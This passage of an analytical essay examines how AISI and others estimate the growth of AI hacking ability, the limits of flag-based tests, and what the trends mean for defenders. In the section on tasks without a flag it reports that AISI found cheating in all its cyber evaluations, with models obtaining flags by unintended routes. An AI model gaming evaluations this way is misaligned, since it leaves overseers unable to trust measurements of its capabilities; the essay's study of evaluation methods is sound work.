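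People have rarely thought this worthwhile for ordinary software. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) suggests that a full formal specification may be worth writing for a widely used security protocol but not for a specialised one with few users. The paper argues that AI agents could make it worthwhile more often by doing much of the work. The mug shop's owner might then only have to read an agent's draft list of rules and cross out the wrong ones.

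Defenders can also make memory corruption harder to exploit without finding every bug. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger browser defences are working, but add that attackers may have become better at hiding. They expect attackers to respond to stronger browsers and phones by using a wider range of targets and techniques. No comparable defence exists for business rules as a class, although machine-checked proofs can enforce any rule that someone has stated.

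If this shift continues, finding the remaining flaws will increasingly require knowledge of the particular program. Defenders would then gain more from employees who know what the software is for than from another AI model.

### How AISI estimates a trend

Forecasts of AI hacking often rely on a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one of the main estimates, which uses a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI assigns each task the time that a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

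Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In its simplest form the curve is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / D),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time.

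AISI's estimate of D was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon would grow to just over two hours after two years if it doubled every eight months, and to about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers have estimated similar doubling times. AISI calculates 4.2 months for software engineering from data published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This agreement makes fast growth on these tasks fairly certain, though the studies share a method and so could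 share its faults.

AISI's tasks are now too easy to fully measure the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models released over the past year, the time-horizon trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a four-month doubling time would shrink to two and a half months. The larger limit also raises the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the trend.

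### Tasks without a flag

AISI's short tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Every puzzle therefore has an automatic check, whatever kind of bug it involves. A website puzzle may well depend on a logic flaw, and the flag would confirm that exploit as reliably as one using a memory error. AISI's estimates don't separate logic flaws from memory errors.

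As in the smart-contract test, the model is also told in advance which effect is forbidden. This makes its task much more like that of an attacker who knows what he wants to steal than that of an engineer reviewing the mug shop's code, who doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The trend could therefore be a reasonable guide to attacks with a visible payoff but a poor one to finding flaws in general.

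Even a flag can mislead, because it shows that the model obtained the text but not that it did so in the way the task was meant to test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Extra computing seems to help mainly on tasks that models can check for themselves. AISI found that more tokens raised scores on hacking, programming and mathematics, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI leaves the reason open but suspects that gains are weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

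If that is right, a test with a small token budget could miss uneven growth. Suppose a model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens is two hours on both checkable and uncheckable tasks, and at 50 million tokens it rises to 14 hours on the checkable ones. If extra tokens didn't help with uncheckable tasks, its horizon on them would still be two hours, a sevenfold gap. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap would widen with each generation.

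A forecaster who extends the trend to uncheckable tasks has to assume how progress on them will compare with progress on checkable ones. If the horizon on checkable tasks is two hours and doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 40 hours, a working week, after about 20 months. If the horizon on uncheckable tasks follows with a constant lag of eight months, it reaches 40 hours after about 28 months. If it starts at two hours but takes twice as long to double, it needs about 41 months. If it has a lasting ceiling below 40 hours, it never gets there. The curve fitted to checkable tasks is the same in every case, so the forecaster cannot use it to choose between these assumptions.

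A single number for "hacking" can mislead in other ways too. In Irregular's tests on 226 challenges that used real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Success on the easiest group rose from 14% to 63%, but neither model solved any of the hardest group. Irregular says that Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks leave out much of what makes real company systems difficult to attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

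AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should help with some of these problems. To measure uneven growth, testers could also run the same models on two sets of tasks of similar length. One set would use flags. The other would hide the goal from the model and use a concealed check to judge the result, as AnonVul does for business rules. This would give testers a separate trend for each set, so they would not have to assume that one trend applies to both.

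### How long defenders have

Defenders with early access to the best models have a head start that ends when similar models become available to everyone. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

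If the gap stays at six months, defenders will get six months at each level of skill on both kinds of bug, though models will reach each level later on logic flaws. Defenders could then use what the best models can do with memory corruption now to anticipate what models will later do with logic flaws.

A six-month lead means 2.8 times the skill when skill doubles every four months, but only 1.7 times when it doubles every eight. If skill at finding logic flaws grows more slowly, restricting access to a new model would therefore protect defenders less against those flaws. But defenders would also have longer to write down the rules their software should follow before any model became good at finding violations.

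If AI ability on logic flaws hit a lasting ceiling, open models would eventually match the best closed ones, and early access would bring no advantage on those flaws. Success would then depend on the knowledge people add, with defenders who know their own software competing against attackers who have worked in the same industry, as Schneier and Lie fear.

The consequences differ most in what defenders should do first:

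| Reading | Consequence for attack | Consequence for defence | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | Logic flaws become cheap to find some months after memory bugs of similar difficulty, first in software that attackers can copy | Use the delay to write down rules and clear the backlog of repairs | The delay between equal scores on the two kinds of bug stays the same over several model releases |
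| Slower growth | Memory corruption makes up a growing share of attacks, while logic flaws still reward skilled people | Fix memory bugs first, then move money to logic flaws as each further memory bug costs more to find | The delay lengthens, and extra tokens raise scores much more on tasks with a check |
| Lasting ceiling | Attackers need inside or industry knowledge to find flaws in unwritten rules, though flaws with a visible payoff may still get cheaper to exploit | Rely on people who know the software, because newer models stop helping with unwritten rules | Scores stay flat over several releases when models lack the rule but keep rising when they have it |
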